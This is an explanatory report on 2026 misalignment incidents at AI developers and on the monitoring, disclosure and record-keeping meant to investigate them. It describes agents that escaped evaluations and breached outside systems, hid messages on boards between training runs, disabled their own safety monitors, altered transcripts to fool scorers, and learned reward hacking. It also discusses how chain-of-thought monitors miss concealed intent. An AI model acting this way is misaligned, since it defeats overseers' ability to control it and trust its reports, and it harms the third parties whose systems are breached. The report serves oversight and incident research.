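On 16 September, OpenAI described six more incidents, all involving unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Models hid mistakes, invented data, used an exposed password-like key and passed messages between training runs. Files also went to public hosting sites without the user's approval in October 2025 and January 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

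Those dates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the last six months. If staff first noticed the behaviour in that period, the October upload went unseen for at least four months. If the wording is imprecise, the discovery delay is unknown.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
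| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | Message board from 12 May; breach 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | By OpenAI, date unknown; by outsiders, late August | 4 September by outsiders; 5 September by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: breaches during tests | From April | Audit in late July | 30 July |
| Meta: breach during testing | Unknown | Unknown | Between late July and 26 August |
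| OpenAI: uploads to public hosts | October 2025 and January 2026 | Unknown | 16 September |
| OpenAI: message board between training runs | From 12 May | Seen by a team around 26 May | August, then 16 September |
| OpenAI: the other four September reports | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |
| OpenAI: training run reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September |
| OpenAI: agents switch off monitoring | 3 and 6 October | Unknown | 20 October |

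The table has too many unknown dates to support an average. Developers more readily publish when a problem occurred or when they announced it than when they first noticed it. Without that last date, outsiders can't tell whether a developer was slow to find the problem or slow to disclose it.

Automated alerts pointed to the Hugging Face agents on 27 June and 19 July, but the June alert didn't lead to a halt, and the July one came six days after the breach had ended. The Next Web therefore exaggerated only slightly when it concluded in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had found their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and never through automated detection.

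### Wider monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. By late October it was monitoring all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the whole transcript before the system alerts a person.

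OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends this to most internal and external use of the company's most advanced models, including all internal use with tools. When software reads every transcript, flaws are no longer missed through sampling, so finding them depends on whether the monitor recognises the behaviour.

Evaluations are worth watching closely. OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. At a rate 100 times lower, a reader would need 100 times as many transcripts to have the same chance of seeing an attack. The trouble also concentrated in hard tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If the incidents followed the same pattern, someone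 who read only runs of those 198 tasks would have seen the behaviour about four times as often as someone who read runs at random.

OpenAI claimed in August that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. The replay is useful evidence that the monitors can recognise such behaviour, but it is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had already tuned them, with hindsight, to catch the kinds of behaviour in this incident.

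The alert was also late if it came only a little over 30 hours before the breach. That would put it near the end of 9 July, almost two days after agents had got back onto the internet. An alert saves time only if somebody acts on it, and the on-call staff did not act on 27 June.

A case from September is more informative because OpenAI didn't know about it in advance. During training, a model used a fault in the network settings to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Press Trust of India, which dated what appears to be the same case to 20 September, reported that OpenAI stopped the run. This was much faster than the 69 days that passed before July's discovery, but one success doesn't show how many similar events the monitors missed.

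There is already some evidence of gaps in monitoring. In early October, agents on two internal coding jobs switched off or removed monitoring tools, and OpenAI had seen other agents launch software with monitoring disabled, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. Monitoring works better when the monitored system can't turn it off. OpenAI also acknowledges that chain-of-thought monitoring is less likely to catch a model that leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

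The monitoring also uses a lot of computing, with an overhead of 20 percent according to The Next Web. That may still be worthwhile for evaluations and training runs that can do harm outside the company. For a model that only drafts text and has no tools, reading a well-chosen sample may be enough.

### False alarms and the decision to pause

When harmful behaviour is rare, even an accurate monitor mostly raises false alarms. Take the service with 5 million sessions a day, of which 500 contain the flaw. A monitor that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 normal sessions would raise 450 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day, so only about 8 percent of its alerts would be real. If the flaw were ten times rarer, fewer than 1 percent would be real.

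Suppose a second reviewer checks these alerts and keeps 90 percent of the real ones and only 1 percent of the false ones. People would then see 405 real alerts and about 50 false ones. But the two stages together would miss 95 of the 500 bad sessions, instead of 50. These figures hold only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If the same harmless activity confuses both, the second one removes far fewer false alarms.

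OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. It treats a flag as a reason for review, not proof that the agent did anything wrong. The replay of the July incident can't measure how often the monitors flag legitimate activity, because a replay of a known disaster contains few harmless runs.

OpenAI's most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

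Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody can show that it is harmless, whereas in June a run continued unless somebody made the case for stopping it. If the rule had applied on 27 June, responders would have had trouble calling the alert false, since they had confirmed that agents were using the store to move through the network. But they might still have ranked it below the most severe level, in which case the 30-minute limit would not have applied. The rule therefore depends on how well OpenAI defines severity, which the company says it is still working on.

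A developer can also estimate how many needless pauses to accept. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 in idle computing and staff time, and letting a real incident continue costs $2 million. Pausing then costs less on average than continuing whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 percent, even if 98 of every 100 pauses are needless. These figures are invented, and the threshold depends on them. Pausing an evaluation usually wastes little because the developer can run it again, but pausing a large training run can leave thousands of chips idle, although engineers can restart it from a checkpoint.

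The calculation leaves out how people react to false alarms. Staff who find 98 needless alarms may stop taking the next one seriously, and researchers who lose work to false alarms have a reason to press for weaker rules. The 30-minute limit doesn't reduce the pressure for weaker rules, but it helps with the first problem because even a responder tired of alarms has to show that this one is false before letting the run continue.

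Resuming work deserves as much care as stopping it. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its evaluations after fixing the known faults, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. Its new response plan will specify who can approve a restart, but the approver also needs some evidence that the behaviour has stopped, for example from a short, closely monitored trial run in which agents have the chance to repeat it.

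OpenAI says that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases. Outsiders can't easily judge how much of this delay is necessary, because a justified delay looks the same as a needless one until someone has checked the system for flaws.

### Deadlines for disclosure

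OpenAI's September framework lets any employee flag a suspected case of misalignment for review by its safety and alignment teams. Fried and Sabin report a target of six business days for publishing cases that are ready for disclosure, and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally ones involving other companies, go on a slower track. OpenAI can also hold back details to meet legal and security obligations. Employees can appeal to senior leaders if their managers overrule a disclosure.

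The early record is fairly good. OpenAI disclosed the October cases of disabled monitoring on 20 October, no more than twelve business days after either event. But these were internal incidents, which are the easiest kind to publish. The Hugging Face breach would have qualified for the slower track, so the targets would not have required OpenAI to announce it any sooner than it did, which was within a day of making the connection. The German wiki would have been a harder test, because the company knew about it for weeks and was busy with a larger incident.

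European rules also set reporting deadlines. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and it reports to regulators, not to the public. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. OpenAI's own framework covers such cases, but it is voluntary.

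A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a flaw mainly helps other developers, who may have the same flaw and not know it. Anthropic audited its runs after OpenAI's announcement in July and found breaches dating back to April. If OpenAI had published what its internal team saw in late May, Anthropic might have started looking almost two months earlier. The deadline can't make a company notice its own flaw any sooner, and it may give managers a reason to avoid formally recognising one, so it is important that any employee has the right to flag a case.

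## How evidence of a flaw is lost, and what to keep

After an employee flags a possible flaw, someone has to work out what the model did and what led to it. A developer can test its current model at any time, but it can't record a run that has already ended. The inquiry therefore depends on the records people kept, and they usually chose what to keep before they knew which questions would matter.

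| Record | What an investigator can do with it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, with tool calls and chain of thought | Reconstruct what the model did and the reasons it wrote down | Deletion dates pass, runs crash or restart, agents tamper with logs |
| Weights and checkpoints | Run the model again and find out when the behaviour appeared | Developers overwrite checkpoints and retire old models |
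| Training data and reward code (the program that scores attempts) | See what training rewarded | Engineers change them between runs |
| Environment versions, including tools, permissions and network settings | Repeat the conditions of the failure | Engineers rebuild the environment to make it safe |
| Decision records | Establish who knew what, and when | Messages expire and staff leave |

Most of these losses come from ordinary housekeeping. Deletion rules remove the oldest transcripts first, including those from when the flaw began. Checkpoints take up a lot of space, so developers delete many of them, but an engineer can't tell from the final weights alone when a behaviour first appeared. With 64 checkpoints, she can find out in about six tests by testing the middle checkpoint and halving the remaining range each time, provided the behaviour persisted once it appeared.

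Software teams normally keep the history of their code, but they more easily lose the record of exactly which scorer, data and settings a training run used. When staff leave, the team loses their unwritten reasons for past choices, such as why an odd test result seemed harmless. Repairs can also destroy evidence, because wiping a compromised environment removes the conditions needed to reproduce the failure.

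### What survived at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how such losses limit what investigators can conclude. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

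The investigators had two main sources: a copy of the agents' main message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, most of them very long. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit it added a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by searching for runs that had touched the board. The broader set made the findings much more useful, because investigators can use a sample chosen for signs of a break-in to help reconstruct the break-in, but not to work out how many agents saw the board and did not take part.

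To estimate what was missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that produced them. They concluded that they had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because agents' environments had restarted, and some appeared to end early. The copy of the board also didn't include some files and messages that the agents had exchanged through outside services.

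None of the transcripts included times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording a time beside each action during the runs would have taken almost no extra work.

Agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the search missed several other cases, and subtler changes would be harder to spot, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the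 board, though they can't rule it out.

The investigators had far fewer records from before 7 July. According to OpenAI, its switch to a new package store on 6 July erased every message on the board agents were using at the time, so the investigators worked almost entirely with data from the new store. From the earlier period they saw one transcript, that of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but the investigators could not check this independently.

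The lack of access to the model mattered more than any of these gaps. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI locked away after the incident. Although the weights still existed, the investigators couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Containing a dangerous model makes it harder to study, but a developer can reduce this conflict by keeping a copy that approved people can run on machines with no outside connection.

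Even the surviving evidence was more than the three investigators could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the agents, do much of the analysis. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The model once missed a large amount of data and another time invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators spot-checked its work but say they probably missed some errors and may not have noticed if it had lied.

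### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

A developer can make tampering much harder by sending each log entry, as it happens, to a separate machine that accepts new entries but refuses changes. It can also link the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and each code hᵢ depends on the current entry and the previous code. Editing entry 40 therefore changes code 40 and every later code. If the developer stores the latest code somewhere the agent can't reach, a reviewer can recalculate the chain and see whether any entry has changed.

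This protects an entry only after someone has recorded it, and can't correct one that was false to begin with. The developer should therefore keep two records of each action, one from the software that runs the model and one from the machine that carries out the command, and compare them. Neither record should depend on a system that the agent can control.

### The access an inquiry needs

Shortly before the visits to OpenAI began, METR listed what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the list, which we can compare with what the investigators received.

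| Access on METR's list | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
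| The ability to search the training data with an AI classifier, for instance to count similar incidents | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| Ablations, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour remains | None, for the same reason |

METR lists ablations as an extra for especially thorough work, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The inquiry at OpenAI took six days on site and covered seven agreed questions. It provides good evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but little about why training had produced a model that would do this. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the chain of thought. Wijk and colleagues say that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced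 some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the missing kinds of access matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in how they grade. One invented flaw was that reward models scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model would add chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers taught the model about these flaws through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit some of them and to conceal the objective.

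Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective within the three days allowed. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it. Customers and most outside researchers have about the same access as the fourth team.

Only one team failed, and it may simply have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their results alone don't show which a developer should keep if it can't keep both. The training data also described the invented flaws outright, which made searching it more useful than it would be for a flaw nobody intended. Still, the experiment supports keeping the training data with the model so that teams can search it later.

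### What old transcripts revealed at Anthropic

In July, Anthropic audited about 141,000 evaluation runs and found break-ins at three organisations. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and found them in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had kept the evidence for at least six months without knowing it was there.

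The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The earlier search had covered about 0.03 percent as many transcripts, all from runs that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet. Its list of those runs was wrong, so a developer needs to keep an index of each run's environment and network settings along with the transcripts.

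The stored records also helped Anthropic correct its diagnosis. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later restarted the models from partway through the old transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether they would act differently. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Claude Mythos 5 more often acknowledged possible harm but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

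That experiment required both the transcripts and the old weights. With the transcripts alone, Anthropic would have had little besides the reasoning it had already misread. Even with good records, Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, though it searched its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series.

METR has been conducting its own inquiry into the four incidents. Its eight-week agreement with Anthropic, which can be extended, gives it transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November 2026, though it had published other work on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. METR's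 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that this assessment is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

Anthropic has since improved its terms for outsiders. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff can publish assessments of risks and incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November report on research speed. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take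 much of the evidence for them on trust.

### How training can spoil the evidence

Developers read a model's chain of thought to see how it reached an action. This reasoning is most useful when training has put no pressure on how it looks. Suppose a model cheats in two attempts at a programming task. In the first, it writes that it will make the test pass without fixing the program. In the second, it takes the same action but writes only that it will "handle the special case". If the scorer sees the reasoning and marks down the first attempt, training makes the second kind more common, so the model continues to cheat but its reasoning no longer reveals it.

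An example with invented figures shows how much evidence this can remove. Suppose 5 percent of runs involve cheating, the reasoning mentions it in 80 percent of those, and honest runs never mention cheating. A run whose reasoning doesn't mention cheating then has about a 1 percent chance of involving it. If training reduces the mentions to 2 percent of cheating runs, that chance rises to about 5 percent, which is what a reviewer would have estimated without reading the reasoning.

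Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed this effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, when they trained a model on programming tasks. A second model read the first model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, and the researchers lowered the reward when it found any. Under strong pressure, the trained model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The researchers recommended against such pressure, even though a little of it had improved behaviour at first.

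Developers can also apply this pressure by accident, because the reasoning and the final answer often pass through the same software. In the safety documents for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already on the market. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of its released models.

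The proportion of the model's reasoning that is unreliable could be lower or higher than the 8 percent share. A scorer may receive the reasoning and ignore it, which does little damage, but a habit that training rewards on one kind of task can also carry over to others. To measure the effect, a developer needs the old reward code, a record of what the scorer received in each run, and a checkpoint from before the error to serve as a clean version for comparison.

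A model's reasoning can mislead even when nobody has graded it. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read the chain of thought, would have caught its incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators should therefore also have the tool calls and their results, so they can check the reasoning against them.

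### What developers promise and what the law requires

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses extensively internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Part of its reasoning was that retiring models limits research on them. Preserved weights let someone rerun an old model and repeat a test from years before. But the promise doesn't cover every intermediate checkpoint, or the data and reward code used in training. The January incident at Anthropic involved an early checkpoint, which is easier to lose than a released model.

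The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for some records of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

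After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider to investigate without delay. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first, but the article does not ban the change. A provider that has to act quickly can protect the evidence by copying the system before changing it.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

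Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation of how they trained and tested each new model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most capable models also agree to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years. Neither the rules nor the code requires a developer to keep every transcript or checkpoint that might later reveal an incident.

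Six months is also shorter than some discovery delays. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so if it had deleted transcripts after six months, it might have lost the relevant one before discovering the incident. The high-risk rules would not have covered that test, but the same thing could happen with a system they do cover.

### Privacy, security and storage

The main objection to keeping more records is that they often contain personal information. Users tell chatbots about their health, their work and their families, and European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. The possibility of finding a flaw one day is a poor reason to keep any particular record, because it could justify keeping every record forever.

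The *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI shows what can happen when preservation has no such limits. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suing the company had argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of infringement. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but now had to keep them. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or customers whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI opposed the order as a threat to privacy, and the general obligation ended in September 2025.

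Later that year, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The people who wrote those chats hadn't expected them to be used in a lawsuit between publishers and OpenAI. An archive that a developer keeps for safety research could likewise become evidence in a dispute unrelated to safety, even if the developer has promised to use it only for investigating flaws, because that promise doesn't bind a court.

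The objection is much weaker for internal tests. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated in 2026 happened during evaluations, in which the user was the developer or one of its partners, so keeping those transcripts for years affects few customers. But an agent that breaks into a real system may copy other people's data into its transcript. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model downloaded user data in bulk. Investigators can replace such data with placeholders and keep the rest of the transcript.

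Keeping a random sample of customer sessions can help a developer estimate when a flaw began, but not find and warn everyone affected. In the hypothetical service with 5 million sessions a day and 500 flawed ones, suppose the developer keeps a random 1 percent of sessions for a year and deletes the rest on schedule after 30 days. It would keep about 5 flawed sessions from each day, and would have a better than 99 percent chance of still having at least one from the first day.

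Some customers don't want the developer to store their conversations at all. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for companies that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This can protect confidential work and still catch problems that the monitor recognises as they happen. But if a developer learns of a new kind of flaw in June, it can't search for it in conversations from May, because they weren't stored. A customer with strict privacy needs could keep its own logs and search them when the developer announces a flaw.

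An archive is also a target for theft, because transcripts of a hacking incident can contain working passwords and a record of successful attacks. METR (2026) sorts its data by sensitivity, placing hidden chains of thought in its second-highest category and information about training methods and internal incidents in the highest. A developer should do something similar, encrypting the most sensitive records and logging who opens them. But the records serve no purpose if the security keeps every investigator from using them, as the inquiry at OpenAI found with the main model.

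Storage costs are a more serious problem for checkpoints than for text. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would cost around $11,500 a year if they averaged 100 kilobytes each, or about 48 terabytes in total. If they averaged 10 megabytes, it would cost about $1.2 million a year. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which would cost $480 a year. To resume training exactly where it stopped, a developer also needs the training algorithm's running totals, which can raise the size to about 14 terabytes. A hundred checkpoints of that size would cost $336,000 a year.

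So a developer can afford to keep the final weights indefinitely, but has good reason to delete some of the checkpoints. It can also drop the running totals from most of the older checkpoints it keeps, because engineers need only the weights to test when a behaviour appeared.

Reading the records can cost far more than storing them. The investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing on roughly 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. A good index, accurate timestamps and a note of each run's settings may therefore save more money than deleting old files.

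### A retention schedule

No general standard sets retention periods for all these records. The schedule below allows for a discovery delay of about a year. A developer that finds flaws later than that should keep records longer.

| Record | Normal period | Once someone suspects a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sessions | 30 days, with a 1 percent sample kept for a year without names, where contracts and law allow | Stop deleting sessions that may show the flaw |
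| Internal tests and agent runs, with tool calls and chain of thought | Two years | Stop deleting all runs in related environments |
| Reinforcement learning runs | 90 days in full, then a random sample and all flagged runs for two years | Stop deleting runs from the affected tasks |
| Final weights of released and widely used internal models | Life of the company | Set up an isolated copy that investigators can run |
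| Intermediate checkpoints | Weekly during training, then about ten spread across the run | Stop thinning them out |
| Training data, reward code and settings for each run | As long as the weights they produced | Make a copy that nobody can edit |
| Environment versions and network settings | As long as the transcripts from them | Copy the environment before repairing it |
| Alerts, approvals and reasons for decisions | Five years | Save related messages and interview staff before they leave |

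Developers have to delete some training data sooner, because a licence expires or a person has a right to have it removed. They can then keep a description of the deleted data and a list of the training runs that used it.

The person who first responds to an alert should be able to put a hold on deletion without asking a manager, because a few weeks of extra storage cost little and nobody can recover a deleted file. Someone else should review the hold within a month or so, so that temporary holds don't become permanent. A hold should last as long as the inquiry. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 test runs, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, 80 days later. A 30-day deletion rule with no hold would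 have erased the transcripts weeks before then.

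## How a flaw passes through training into later models

Developers often keep training a model while they look for the cause of a flaw. If the flawed behaviour is rewarded, further training makes it more common. A later model trained on the flawed model's text or scores can then learn the same behaviour, even after someone has fixed the original cause.

### How a shortcut becomes a habit

An agent may first find a shortcut by chance. OpenAI found two examples when it reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face breach. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, only by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. The agent discovered that it could write files into the hidden copy's environment, used this to read the original program, and submitted that program as its own work. In the other, an agent had to make a post on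 a practice social media site show a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent found that its browser ran with full administrator rights and used them to change the time. Both kinds of attempt earned reward, so training made similar attempts more likely.

The second task was impossible by the intended route, and only attempts that break the rules can score on such a task. When a task is merely hard, honest attempts sometimes succeed, and training strengthens them too. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it is difficult to ensure that every task in such large training runs has a proper solution. It also can't simply punish every shortcut, because users sometimes want an agent to find one.

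A simplified model shows how such a habit can stay hidden for a long time and then seem to appear suddenly. Let p be the share of attempts that use the shortcut, and suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of using it, p/(1 − p), by the same factor g. Then

odds after n rounds = starting odds × gⁿ

If the shortcut starts at 1 attempt in 10,000 and g is 1.1, it takes about 48 rounds to reach 1 percent of attempts, and another 48 to reach half of them. These figures are invented and real training is less regular, but they show why it helps to read transcripts throughout a run. Someone who reads 300 random transcripts in every round has a 95 percent chance of seeing the shortcut by about round 24, when it appears in only 1 attempt in 1,000.

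OpenAI found a rise of this kind when it reviewed the stored reasoning from the runs that contributed to the breach. Cheating became more common over those runs. Out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent searches the surrounding computer systems for a way past a restriction, also became more common in one of them. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate in one run, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

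These trends alone don't prove that reward caused the rise, because a model also gets better at finding loopholes as it becomes more capable. The individual cases make reward a more convincing explanation, because in them the attempts that broke the rules were the ones that earned it.

A habit can also spread beyond the tasks that first rewarded it. OpenAI trained its models to work together through an approved collaboration tool, and believes this led to the improvised message boards. During training, agents that found notes in shared systems sometimes inferred that other agents were present and began collaborating there, even when the approved tool was switched off. Training then reinforced this behavior, which probably helps explain why agents set up a new board in July after OpenAI took the first one offline.

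### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the clearest public accounts of a behaviour passing from one model to the next. It describes how the company's models developed a harmless flaw, a habit of using metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins in its responses asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

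The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they clustered in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins. Goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with it as without it.

To find out why, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet as creature words became more common there, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality.

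The habit could then enter training data. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When the examples mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model more likely to mention them too, and its outputs supply more such examples for later training. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were appropriate.

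OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Staff noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppresses mentions of the creatures, and published a command for users who want them back.

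The case supports the idea that repairing a flaw takes much more work once a new training run begins. Removing the reward and filtering the data protected future models, but GPT-5.5 needed its own fix, which left the habit in its weights. If OpenAI had traced the cause in November, it might have kept the goblins out of GPT-5.5. The case doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from the example answers and how much from rewards during its own training. OpenAI would have had to train a version without the goblin examples to separate the two. An odd word is also unusually easy to search for, whereas a word filter wouldn't find a tendency to sound too certain, which could spread in the same way.

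### When cheating changes other behaviour

The goblins were only a change of style, but a model that learns to cheat may also start behaving badly where there is nothing to cheat on, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly around the point in training when models began to reward hack, with no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. The start of hacking is therefore a useful warning, and developers can use it to choose which checkpoint to return to.

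The most successful repair in these experiments was inoculation prompting, which meant training models with instructions that presented hacking as acceptable. These models scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. This may be because a model that hacks with permission isn't learning to disobey. But inoculation only limits how far the damage spreads, and the model may still hack. It also has to happen during training, so a developer that discovers the hacking afterwards must repeat that part of the run to use it.

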